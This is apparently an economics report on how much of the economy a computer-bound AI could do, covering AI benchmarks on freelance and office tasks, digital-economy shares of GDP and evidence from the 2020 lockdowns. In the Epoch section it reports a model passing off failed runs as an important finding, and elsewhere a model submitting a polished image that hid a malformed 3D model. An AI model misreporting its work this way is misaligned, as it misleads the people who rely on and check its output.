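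The overlap makes it hard to tell how AI has affected employment. Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries to study why employers now hire fewer junior workers. On its own, a two-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that many studies could be attributing an effect of remote work to AI, but they do not rule out strong effects of AI on work.

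This warning is relevant to the finding in Schubert (2025), *Organizational Technology Ladders*, that firms more exposed to generative AI reduced their demand for remote workers after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* puts the fall in remote postings at about 19 percent among firms with many exposed jobs, with little change at other firms. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were starting to replace work that arrives and leaves as data.

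The decline may have other causes, such as return-to-office policies. Exposed firms are largely those that hired the most remote workers during the pandemic, so they also had the most room to cut back when employers began calling people into the office. Schubert compares exposed firms with a weighted mix of other firms, which should remove differences that existed before ChatGPT but may not remove the effect of a policy change at about the same time. I would therefore treat the 19 percent as suggestive. Hansen and colleagues also found American employers still advertising far more remote work in mid-2026 than in 2019, so remote hiring in general has not collapsed.

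A later version of *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) gives more detailed evidence for an effect in the other direction, from remote work to AI. It compares firms that faced different amounts of pressure from rival employers to offer remote work. An increase of 10 percentage points in a firm's remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of its postings that mentioned generative AI by 0.4 percentage points in 2023 and 2024. Firms that had gone remote had also hired more people with technical and managerial skills, which seems to have made AI easier to adopt. Employers that already send assignments and receive results over a network have less to reorganize when they use software to do the work.

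### Tests on freelance projects

Exposure scores are based on people's opinions of what AI could do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead gave AI 240 freelance projects and had people judge the results. Most of the projects came from professionals on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. They include architectural drawings, animated videos, product designs and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

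For each project, the AI received the client's brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work passed.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 projects out of 240. Those projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total value of about $144,000. Evaluators found incomplete work in 36 percent of the AI deliverables they reviewed, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. They found poor quality in 46 percent and corrupted or unusable files in about 18 percent.

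The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best rate was 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Part of the rise may have come from equipping the models better. The testers gave each model a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticized drafts and sent them back for revision. This is a fair test of what a digitally confined AI can do, because anyone who deployed one for real work would presumably equip it just as well.

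The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50. The median project had cost $200 when a person did it. An AI that spends its whole budget and succeeds on one project in six is not yet a cheap replacement for a freelancer, particularly since someone has to check which one succeeded.

Checking the work is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, almost three times the rate human evaluators gave it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the underlying 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the model in the right software to notice the flaws.

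The projects do not represent all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management, so an AI could score 100 percent and still be unable to do either. But they also excluded back-end software development, one of the things AI does best, because evaluators could not easily judge it on a web-based platform. The automation rate could therefore be too high or too low for remote work in general. It is also several months old, and developers have since released stronger models.

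### Well-specified tasks and ordinary office work

OpenAI's GDPval gives a much more favorable picture. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025, when the best agent could complete only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects, models were already near parity with professionals on GDPval's tasks. They say this is because GDPval covers particular kinds of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administrative work, while their projects run from the brief to the finished product. GDPval also gives models the context in advance, whereas office workers can spend much of the day finding out what the task is and who has the relevant file.

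In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP. They think a test of leading models should concentrate on fields where AI will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and their own test leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but broad coverage is better for estimating how much of a society's activity an AI could carry out. Mercor, which sells data and expert labor to AI developers, matched 29 AI tests to O*NET in *A benchmark map of the US economy* and found that they cover only 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent.

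In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the AI's work on every one of these tasks would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65 percent does not mean that the AI could do 65 percent of the work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their text too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which someone who read only the write-up could easily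 have believed.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

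Epoch's results come from a small research organization with demanding standards, and they leave out some of the AI's successes by design. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep dropping tasks once AI can do them, AI will always look unready on the tasks that remain.

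Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed, judging Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. This is compatible with Epoch's findings, since a model can do most of a task at an expert level and still make one mistake that spoils the result. Mollick adds that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

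### Which numbers limit an AI's reach

| Figure | What it counts | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 34% and 56% | O*NET tasks that models labeled as remote or as not physical | The limit of direct reach in existing jobs |
| 80% and 19% | Workers with at least a tenth, or at least half, of their tasks exposed | Where AI could save time |
| 43% | American workers who say they use generative AI at work | Adoption |
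| 15.8% | Freelance projects on which an AI matched a professional | Skill in July 2026 |
| 65% and 82% | Average share of Epoch's criteria that the best model met | Skill in October and November 2026 |

Only the shares of remote tasks indicate the limits of what can be done through a computer, and they do so only roughly. They exclude what can be done indirectly, and they reflect how work is organized now. For example, accepting a deposit over a counter is an on-site task, but it becomes unnecessary if the customer sends the money by phone.

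The test scores measure AI's skill, not a limit of this kind. Human freelancers had already completed all 240 projects on a computer, so every project was within direct reach from the start, and Fable 5 failed 84 percent of them only because it lacked the skill. For the same reason, multiplying 15.8 percent by 34 percent does not give the share of the economy's tasks that AI can now do. The projects are not a sample of O*NET's tasks, and the automation rate rose sixfold in nine months while the share of work that people can do remotely hardly changed.

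## The digital economy as a share of output

Governments also publish figures for the digital economy as a share of GDP. These range from under 10 percent to over 40 percent, mostly because definitions differ. For China alone, estimates for 2024 and 2025 run from 10.5 to 43.8 percent.

The narrow definition covers industries that supply digital goods and services, such as software, chip making and telecommunications. The broad definition also includes the extra output that other industries produce because of digital technology, such as the additional cement a plant makes because software schedules its kilns. Neither definition depends on whether a person could do the work through a computer.

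### The narrow definition

The American figure comes from a *satellite account*, a supplementary set of tables that regroups figures from the national accounts around one subject without changing GDP. BEA notes that the digital account uses the same framework as GDP, so one can compare their size and growth rates.

BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) covers four categories:

- infrastructure, which means computer hardware and software
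- e-commerce, both retail and wholesale
- digital services that customers pay for, such as cloud computing, telecommunications and internet access
- the budgets of federal nondefense agencies whose services directly support the digital economy

The U.S. digital economy accounted for 10.0 percent of GDP, or $2.6 trillion, in 2022, according to the BEA infographic *Digital Economy*. It employed 8.9 million people, who earned $1.3 trillion in compensation. Software was the largest item, at 24 percent of the digital economy's value added, followed by telecommunications at 18 percent and wholesale e-commerce at 16 percent.

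The account includes much work that an agent without a body could not do. Of its 8.9 million jobs, 22 percent are in wholesale trade and 9 percent in manufacturing, so some of these people assemble equipment or move boxes around a warehouse. The account also leaves out most people who work at computers. Only 4 percent of the jobs, or about 360,000, are outside information, professional and business services, wholesale, manufacturing and retail, and that remainder has to cover banks, insurers, schools and hospitals. Professional and business services have 34 percent of the jobs, but about four fifths of those are in computer systems design, so few of them can be for accountants and lawyers.

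The 2022 figure is the last one. BEA's *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics* lists the digital economy among the products affected by budget or resource constraints and dates the announcement to July 2024. The American Statistical Association also records that the agency stopped the account. BEA's more recent work, listed on its *Digital Economy* page, is mostly about AI and how to value data as an asset. The United States therefore has no official figure of this kind for the years since ChatGPT appeared.

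The Philippines still publishes a similar account. BusinessWorld's *Digital economy share of GDP steady at 9.8%* (2026) reports that infrastructure produced 65.4 percent of the digital total in 2025 and e-commerce 32.2 percent. E-commerce employed 7.87 million of the 10.39 million workers, or about 76 percent, but its value added per worker was only about 112,000 pesos, compared with 740,000 in infrastructure. Government digital services made up 0.3 percent of the total, which can hardly reflect how much of their work officials do on computers.

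China also has a narrow measure, which covers 126 detailed "core industries" that either supply digital technology or depend on it entirely. *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2025) puts their value added at 14.1 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5 percent of GDP. Manufacturing of digital products contributed 34 percent of this. The core industries' share of GDP was 9.9 percent in 2023, according to Xinhua's *China's digital economy, culture, tourism sectors see expanded shares of GDP* (2025).

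The American, Philippine and Chinese shares are all close to 10 percent, although the three countries differ greatly in income and in what they produce. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the accounts cover different things in different years. Dingel and Neiman's share of teleworkable jobs rises with national income, but the narrow digital share shows no such pattern across these three countries. A country can have a large digital sector because it assembles phones, or a small one because it imports the software used in its offices, even if every office uses it.

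### Rapid growth and falling prices

The digital sector has grown much faster than the rest of the economy. In 2022 its value added, adjusted for price changes, rose 6.3 percent in the United States, while GDP rose 1.9 percent. In 2020 the sector's value added rose 6.5 percent, while GDP fell 2.2 percent.

Other rich countries show the same pattern. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates in *The growth outlook of the ICT sector* (2024) that the information and communication technology (ICT) sector grew by an average of 6.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2023 in 27 member countries, about three times as fast as their economies as a whole. In 2023 it grew by 7.6 percent. The estimates come from a model that uses online search data to fill in for late official statistics. The long-run average is probably more reliable than the figure for a single recent year or country.

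Despite such growth rates, the digital sector's share of GDP has risen slowly. In an earlier edition of the American account, BEA (2019) found that the digital economy's real value added grew by 9.9 percent a year from 1998 to 2017, compared with 2.3 percent for the whole economy. Its share of GDP rose only from 5.9 percent in 1997 to 6.9 percent in 2017 because digital prices fell by roughly 70 percent relative to prices in general. If digital prices had moved in line with other prices, the share would have reached nearly a quarter by 2017.

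If a firm replaces a computer with one that does ten times as much for the same price, the digital share of GDP does not rise. This is one reason income from computers and software is still only a small part of national income. It also means that the digital share can rise slowly while what people and machines do with data expands rapidly.

The 6.9 percent for 2017 and the 10.0 percent for 2022 are not directly comparable. The 2019 edition, which gave the 2017 figure, included only items that BEA classed as "primarily digital", so some of the increase comes from wider coverage.

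### From a tenth of GDP to two fifths

CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026) gives the largest estimate, putting China's digital economy at 59.2 trillion yuan in 2024, or 43.8 percent of GDP. The estimate includes both the digital industries and the added output and efficiency that traditional industries get from using digital technology. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute under China's industry ministry. It publishes the report annually and describes its figures as academic research, not official statistics.

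The National Data Administration's official broad figure is lower, at 49 trillion yuan for 2025, or about 35 percent of GDP (Li 2026, *China's digital push accelerates*). The core industries account for just over 14.7 trillion. The other roughly 34 trillion, about 70 percent of the total, presumably comes from a fifth category in the official classification, industries that digital technology has made more efficient. The agency's head had already announced the 49 trillion as a projection on December 30, 2025 (Gao 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*).

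*The Impact of China's Digital Economy Development on Value-Added Tax* (Zou, 2026), a study from a Peking University think tank, gives a third estimate of 34.4 trillion yuan for 2025, or 24.5 percent of GDP. It also explains the extra step in more detail. For each traditional industry, it adds two amounts: the output attributable to digital equipment and software that firms use in place of labor, buildings and other inputs, and the extra output that comes from digital technology making all the inputs more productive.

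Suppose a furniture factory produces value added of 100 million yuan. Its computers and software contribute 8 million of this, and using them to run the whole factory more efficiently contributes another 4 million. The broad definition counts this 12 million as digital. The narrow definition counts none of the factory's value added, but it does count that of the company that wrote the software.

| Estimate | Year | Share of GDP | Definition |
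|---|---|---|---|
| BEA, earlier edition | 2017 | 6.9% | Narrow, "primarily digital" items only |
| Philippine account | 2025 | 9.8% | Narrow |
| BEA, last edition | 2022 | 10.0% | Narrow |
| National Bureau of Statistics of China | 2024 | 10.5% | Narrow |
| Zou | 2025 | 24.5% | Broad |
| National Data Administration | 2025 | About 35% | Broad |
| CAICT | 2024 | 43.8% | Broad |

The Chinese estimates mostly agree on the size of the digital industries, which Zou puts at 15.9 trillion yuan in 2025, compared with the official 14.7 trillion. Almost all of the disagreement is over the contribution to other industries. Researchers cannot observe this contribution directly and have to infer it from a model. Zou estimates it at 18.5 trillion yuan, while the official figures imply about 34 trillion.

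In a group of miscellaneous manufacturing industries, Zou's model estimates an efficiency gain of 10.1 percent of value added in 2010, minus 16.2 percent in 2015 and 4.9 percent in 2020. The usefulness of computers in these factories seems unlikely to have changed that much. In farming, the estimated gain reached 20.2 percent in 2025. Zou connects this with the fall in farm employment from 366 million people in 2002 to 163 million in 2024, as people and machines worked together more productively. Tractors, better seed and larger farms surely contributed as well, and it is unclear how well the model separates their effects from those of digital technology.

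### How digital is a bank?

A bank is a useful test case because nearly all of its work is done on computers. Its staff use them to assess loans, check customers' identities and settle payments, and its main product, an account balance, is an entry in a database.

None of the four categories in the American account covers banking. If a bank pays a cloud company to store its records, the cloud company's value added counts as digital, but the bank's value added from lending and taking deposits does not.

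The broad definition includes banks, but the share of their output it counts as digital depends on the method. For Chinese finance and insurance in 2025, Zou attributes 3.8 percent of value added to digital inputs and 6.2 percent to efficiency gains, for a total of 10 percent. That places finance thirteenth of 17 industries, below farming at 22 percent and construction at 29 percent. In a separate analysis of business costs, CAICT groups industries by their spending on digital inputs and gets nearly the opposite order, with finance in the most digital group, construction in the middle and farming in the least digital.

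Both rankings can be right, because spending on computers differs from their contribution to output as estimated with a model. Neither measures the share of work that consists of handling data. A construction firm, for example, may gain a great deal from planning software and still need people to pour every foundation.

People sometimes describe the broad digital economy as all output that depends on digital inputs. Taken literally, this would include the entire output of banks, most airlines and many hospitals, since they could not operate for a day without computers. The digital share of a rich country's GDP would then approach 100 percent. The Chinese estimates avoid this by counting only the contribution attributed to digital technology.

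| Rule | Share of the bank's value added that counts as digital |
|---|---|
| BEA's satellite account | None of its banking |
| Zou's method, at the Chinese industry average | About 10% |
| All output that depends on digital inputs | 100% |

The share of output that a digitally confined AI could reach is probably between the last two rows. Dingel and Neiman count 76 percent of finance and insurance jobs as teleworkable. The rest include bank tellers and guards, and even the remote staff depend on someone to maintain the servers.

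### Services that a network can deliver

Trade statistics come closer to measuring direct reach through the category of *digitally deliverable* services, which a provider can deliver remotely over a computer network. The category includes finance and insurance, software, consulting, engineering, architecture, research, and some education and health services. It counts all of a bank's exports of financial services.

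UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology* reports that digitally deliverable services made up 56 percent of global services exports in 2025. Developed economies exported almost $4.2 trillion of them and developing economies about $1.3 trillion. World trade in goods and services came to $34.65 trillion that year, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026), so these services were about 16 percent of all trade. Digitally deliverable services made up only 15 percent of services exports from the least developed countries, the United Nations' category for the poorest economies.

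Digitally deliverable services are those that could be delivered over a network, whether or not they were. An engineer might email drawings to a foreign client or fly out to present them, and trade records often don't distinguish the two. BEA says this is why it measures what is deliverable. The totals are therefore an upper limit on the trade actually delivered over networks, as UNCTAD's *International trade* notes.

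The 56 percent would also be a poor guide to services sold domestically. Services that are easy to send over a network are easy to export, while a nursing home or a hairdresser sells almost entirely to people nearby. Some of the exports also involve very little current work, because they include charges for the use of intellectual property. A company that licenses an old patent to a foreign manufacturer adds the whole fee to the total. The share can also rise without any growth in digital trade. It rose sharply during the pandemic partly because transport, accommodation and construction exports were depressed.

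Even so, these figures are better evidence about reach than the digital shares of GDP. They show that customers in other countries already spend up to $5.5 trillion a year on services that a provider could supply remotely. To estimate how much of GDP is within direct reach, a statistical agency would have to apply the same test to domestic output, counting the bank's loan decisions but not the assembly of its computers.

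## What the 2020 lockdowns showed about production from home

No statistical agency has worked out how much of GDP people could deliver over a network, but governments unintentionally ran a rough test in 2020. At the end of March, 80 percent of the world's population lived in countries that required workplaces to close, according to *World Employment and Social Outlook 2023*, a report by the UN's International Labour Organization. Firms had a few days to find out which of their work could continue from home.

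The economy ran partly online during the 2020 lockdowns. Output fell much less than one would expect from how empty workplaces became, in large part because people worked from home. But nearly half of the Americans who kept their jobs did not work from home at all, and those who did relied on people who still drove trucks, ran power plants and stocked shelves.

### How many people worked at home

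The most detailed American count of remote workers comes from the Remote Life Survey, described in *How Many Americans Work Remotely?* (Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues, 2023). The team and the polling company Gallup surveyed 6,672 adults in October and November 2020. The results below cover those who had a job both before and during the pandemic.

| How often people worked from home | Before February 2020 | October 2020 |
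|---|---|---|
| Always | 8.0% | 31.6% |
| 3 to 4 times a week | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| About once a week | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| Less often | 15.4% | 6.7% |
| Never | 63.8% | 46.4% |

53.5 percent worked from home at least sometimes. That includes people who did so only once or twice in the past month, so the 31.6 percent figure is more relevant to whether whole jobs can move out of the workplace.

The official figure for the same period was only 22 percent. It comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households, which asked whether people had worked at home "because of the coronavirus pandemic". Someone who had always worked at home could truthfully answer no. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded people who already worked from home before the pandemic, their figure fell from 53.5 to 28.2 percent, which closes about 80 percent of the gap.

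The Remote Life Survey, by contrast, probably overstates remote work, because its sample contains too many people in jobs suited to it. By Dingel and Neiman's classification, about 53 percent of the sample's work could be done from home, compared with 38 percent in the official survey. Adjusting the sample to match the official mix of occupations lowers the share who always worked at home by about five percentage points. A third survey, which asked how many days people had commuted in the previous week, found that only 19 to 21 percent of workers were fully remote in the last three months of 2020.

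Among people who answered the survey on the web, 31.4 percent always worked from home, compared with 6.3 percent of those who answered by mail. But so few workers answered by mail that leaving them out would have raised the overall share by only 1.6 percentage points.

Between 20 and 30 percent of employed Americans probably worked entirely from home in the autumn of 2020. That is more than half of the 37 percent that Dingel and Neiman thought feasible.

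All of these shares leave out people who lost their jobs. Suppose 30 of 100 workers are at home and 70 are on site, and then 10 of the on-site workers are laid off. The share at home rises from 30 to 33 percent, although nobody has switched to working from home. Restaurants and hotels cut far more jobs than software firms did, so some of the apparent rise in remote work in 2020 came from layoffs.

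### How far output fell

Eberly, Haskel and Mizen indirectly estimated how much people produced at home, which a count of those people does not show, in *"Potential capital", working from home and economic resilience*, a July 2026 paper on 13 OECD countries. They calculated how far output would have fallen if only the people and equipment still in use at workplaces had produced anything, then compared the result with the actual fall. "Potential capital" is their name for the home offices, laptops and internet connections that households already had but had not used for paid work.

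A 2021 draft of the paper gives labor a weight of two thirds in output and capital one third, both conventional values, so a 3 percent fall in hours alone would reduce output by 2 percent. The stock of buildings and machines hardly changes in three months, but an office or a lathe contributes nothing while idle. Eberly and colleagues therefore used energy consumption to estimate how much of the workplace capital was in use.

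The figures below are average changes for the 13 countries from the first quarter of 2020 to the second. They are in log points, which are close to percentages when the change is small.

| Step | Log points |
|---|---|
| Fall in hours worked at the workplace | 24 |
| Fall in output from those lost hours (two thirds of 24) | 16 |
| Further fall in output from idle workplace capital | About 5 |
| Fall in output with workplace inputs only | 21 |
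| Actual fall in output | 12 |

The expected fall in output of 16 log points comes from a blog post that Eberly, Haskel and Mizen published with the paper, *Why didn't economic output fall even further during the COVID-19 pandemic?* The paper puts the expected fall at 21. The two figures are compatible because the 16 covers only lost hours, while the 21 also covers the equipment that nobody was there to use. The 5 in the table is the difference, and it implies that the use of workplace capital fell by roughly 15 log points.

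The 21-point fall is the better comparison, because when people stopped going to the office, the office went unused too. Labor and equipment at home offset 9 of those 21 log points, or a little over two fifths. In percentages, output fell by about 11 percent instead of about 19. In the United States it fell by 8.2 log points, roughly half of what it would have been otherwise.

The estimates changed between versions. The 2021 version estimated a fall of 14 log points instead of 26 for six countries, an offset of 12, and an American fall of 9.4. In the later version the offset is 9 log points, which is nearly the same proportion of the fall.

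There are two reasons to be cautious about the split between home and workplace. First, furloughed workers were at home but produced nothing, while governments paid most of their wages. Eberly and colleagues had good British data on furlough, but for continental Europe they had to scale the British figures using Google's data on people's movements. Second, restaurants and similar businesses produce relatively little per hour, so when they close, average output per hour rises even if nobody works any better. This change in the mix of industries probably explains some of the 6-point rise in business productivity that Eberly and colleagues still find in the second quarter after allowing for home equipment.

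There is stronger evidence that digital equipment helped. Industries that had invested more in information technology before the pandemic moved more of their staff home. *Local Labour Market Resilience*, by Ben Yahmed, Berlingieri and Brüll (2025), reaches a similar conclusion by comparing local labor markets within Germany. Early in the pandemic, the share of workers on short-time work (reduced hours with government support) differed by up to 30 percentage points between areas, and areas with more digital capital and more scope for home working held up better.

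### The people who stayed on site

Governments published lists of essential activities that had to continue. The ILO used these lists to estimate that key workers make up 52 percent of the workforce across 90 countries, and 34 percent in high-income countries. The count leaves out occupations that people can do remotely, so it is close to a count of workers who had to be physically present. They grew and sold food, cleaned streets and buses, transported goods, kept public order and cared for the sick. The ILO also found that they died of COVID-19 at higher rates than other workers.

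An estimate for the United States from early in the pandemic gives a similar share. For *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic*, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2020) judged which of 332 work activities people could do from home and combined these judgments with Italy's list of essential industries. They found that 56 percent of American workers could not work remotely. About a fifth of all workers could not work remotely and had non-essential jobs. Subtracting them leaves roughly 35 to 37 percent of workers in essential jobs that they had to do on site.

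Out of 100 workers in a rich country, about 44 could work from home, about 36 kept working at their usual workplace, and about 20 could do neither. Most of those 20 were poorly paid. The study predicted that around four in ten of the lowest-paid quarter of workers would be at risk of losing work, compared with fewer than one in ten of the highest-paid quarter.

It also predicted that US output would immediately fall by 22 percent, which it described as an approximate lower bound on the initial shock. The actual fall over the second quarter was less than half of that. Italy's rules were probably stricter than those in most American states, and the quarter included June, when many businesses had reopened. Even so, forecasters who assumed that non-essential on-site work would stop seem to have underestimated how much would continue.

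Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues called their figure a lower bound because they had ignored how jobs depend on one another. In their example, a steel plant's accountants can work from home, but the plant makes no steel if the steelworkers can't come in.

### How closures spread between industries

The same thing happens between industries. A closed restaurant stops buying from its suppliers, and a closed parts factory leaves its customers without parts. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) models both effects for the British economy, dividing it into 55 industries and simulating it one day at a time. In the model, an industry's output each day is limited by its available workers, its stock of inputs or its orders, whichever allows the least.

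The difficult part is deciding which inputs an industry needs. Economic statistics record that steel companies buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and client lunches. A model that treats every input as indispensable would therefore predict that closing restaurants stops steel production, while a model that lets firms swap inputs freely would allow steel to be made without iron. Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts to rate each input by whether production could continue for two months without it. Iron and energy are critical to steel production, for example, but management consultants are not.

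This approach was accurate for the economy as a whole. In May 2020 the team forecast that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019, and the official estimate was 22.1 percent. The Bank of England had expected a fall of about 30 percent, and the median forecast by other institutions was 16.6 percent. When the team later reran the model with every input treated as indispensable, output fell by about 50 percent in the two most severe scenarios.

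The model was less reliable for individual industries. British car factories were not legally required to close, but in April they produced only 7 percent of their normal output, far less than the model predicted. However, the model did capture some links between industries. Makers of cement, lime and plaster recovered in June because builders, who buy almost half of their output, had gone back to work.

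In the model, an industry's size is also a poor guide to how much other industries depend on it. Pichler and colleagues simulated an 80 percent cut in the workforce of one industry at a time. The cut to machinery repair and installation, which makes up less than half a percent of the economy, reduced total output by about half within a month. The same cut to recreational and personal services, a group at least six times as large, reduced total output by only 6 percent. I would not put much weight on the exact figure for repairs, since real firms would postpone some of them, train their own staff or pay more for a repairer. Repairers kept working in 2020, so the lockdowns did not show what would happen without them.

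A Japanese simulation shows how much such results depend on firms' ability to adapt. *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains* (Inoue and Todo, 2020) uses records of nearly a million firms to model a complete shutdown of non-essential production in central Tokyo, which accounts for 21 percent of Japan's output. After a month, the country's daily output was 86 percent lower. In the simulation, firms cannot find new suppliers and hold about nine days of stock, and closed firms produce nothing, so their office staff do not work from home. Japan's actual state of emergency was much milder and relied on requests instead of orders. Events therefore did not test the forecast, which is best read as an estimate of what could happen if a large city stopped work and nobody adapted.

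### Lessons and medical visits by video

GDP is a poor measure of what happened to schools and clinics. American statisticians measure the output of public schools largely by its cost, so a teacher who taught by video for full pay added about as much to GDP as before. British statisticians try to count the services themselves, such as lessons and operations. This is one reason British government consumption fell by 17.5 percent in the second quarter, according to the figures Pichler and colleagues collected. Countries that measured output by cost would have recorded a much smaller fall for the same lost lessons.

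The Netherlands provides a good test of remote schooling, because its pupils sat national tests shortly before and after schools closed for eight weeks, and nearly all of them had internet access at home. In *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen compared the progress of about 350,000 primary school pupils with that of pupils in earlier years. Pupils lost about 3 percentile points, or 0.08 standard deviations, which the researchers equate with a fifth of a school year. The schools were closed for about that long, so the average pupil learned little or nothing from home. Losses were up to 60 percent larger for children whose parents had less education.

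Teachers and pupils had little time to prepare, so these results may understate what well-designed online teaching can do. They also concern children under 12, and university students may well have coped better. But the Dutch results are a serious problem for estimates that count almost all teachers as able to work from home, because these teachers did work from home and most of the learning they were meant to produce did not happen.

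Results in medicine were more mixed. *Use and Content of Primary Care Office-Based vs Telemedicine Care Visits During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the US* (2020), by Caleb Alexander and colleagues, found that phone and video visits rose from about 1 percent of American primary care visits in the second quarters of 2018 and 2019 to 35 percent in the second quarter of 2020. Office visits fell by half and total visits fell by 21 percent, so remote visits replaced more than half of the lost office visits.

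However, a count of appointments doesn't show that blood pressure and cholesterol checks were less common at remote visits. Doctors or nurses checked blood pressure at 70 percent of office visits but at only 10 percent of remote ones. The difference was smaller for cholesterol, which they checked at 22 percent of office visits and 14 percent of remote ones. Some patients who chose a video call presumably didn't need a blood pressure check, and a patient with a home monitor can read out the result. But high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a patient could be satisfied with a remote visit that missed it.

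### Did the economy run online?

The argument that the 2020 lockdowns showed most output does not need a workplace has several steps that are weaker than they look. It is roughly that workplaces closed, people went home, and most output survived.

Many workplaces stayed open during the lockdowns, and about a third of the workforce in rich countries kept going to work. Without them, everyone else would have had to stop working. An analyst working from her bedroom in April 2020 still needed electricity, groceries and a phone network. The lockdowns therefore show how much output remote workers can add while physical services continue, but not how much they could produce without those services. They also don't show how easily remote and in-person work can replace each other over several years, though some economists have tried to estimate this from the same data.

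People also chose which tasks to keep doing. They naturally continued the work that moved home easily and postponed the rest, such as site inspections, routine surgery and machine servicing. A building manager can put off checking the roof for three months with little harm, but not for three years. Pichler and colleagues asked their analysts about a two-month interruption for much the same reason, and warn that their assumptions about which inputs firms can do without hold only for a limited time. Output in one quarter therefore probably overstates what the same arrangement could have sustained over a longer period.

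Government support is often given as another reason for discounting the results, and it does mean that stable incomes are not evidence of stable production. In Britain, wages and salaries fell by only 1.1 percent in the second quarter while output fell by more than a fifth, largely because the state paid 80 percent of the wages of furloughed workers. But furlough payments do not count as output, so they do not inflate the 12-point figure directly. They supported output indirectly, by keeping firms from going bankrupt and leaving households with money to spend, some of it on things that remote workers produced. It is hard to say how much output would have been lost without them.

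Other features of 2020 made remote work look worse than it is. Many parents were looking after children during working hours, and firms had no time to plan. Some output disappeared because customers were afraid of infection, even though the service was still available. For example, trains kept running almost empty. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expected lower demand alone to reduce US output by about 8 percent. A planned move to remote work in normal times would avoid most of these losses.

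The lockdown evidence is also limited because people kept their existing working relationships when they went home. Colleagues already knew whom to ask and whose judgment to trust, customers had signed contracts, and banks had years of records on the firms they lent to. More than a third of the workers in the Remote Life Survey had worked from home at least occasionally before the pandemic. Eberly and colleagues note that the position is less clear for new employees, who have not yet built a reputation. Three months was too short to find out whether a firm could hire strangers, train them and win new customers without anyone meeting. Companies that have never had an office and experiments on remote productivity are better evidence on this. The question matters a good deal for a digitally confined AI, which would often have to begin with no colleagues, customers or track record.

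## Whether physical work limits what digital work can add

If AI systems could do every remote task at almost no cost, a country could have as much accounting, design and programming as it wanted, but no more bricklayers, nurses or truck drivers than before. Economists disagree widely about how much richer the country would be. One simple formula gives a gain of about a fifth under some assumptions and an economy 300 times as large under others.

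### Farming and textiles

Most of the disagreement is about the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose remote work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to physical work. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use only about 5 percent more remote work relative to physical work, so remote work's share of their spending falls. If it is 2, they use about 20 percent more and the share rises. The scarcer input limits output when the elasticity is below 1, but it matters less and less as the other input grows when the elasticity is above 1.

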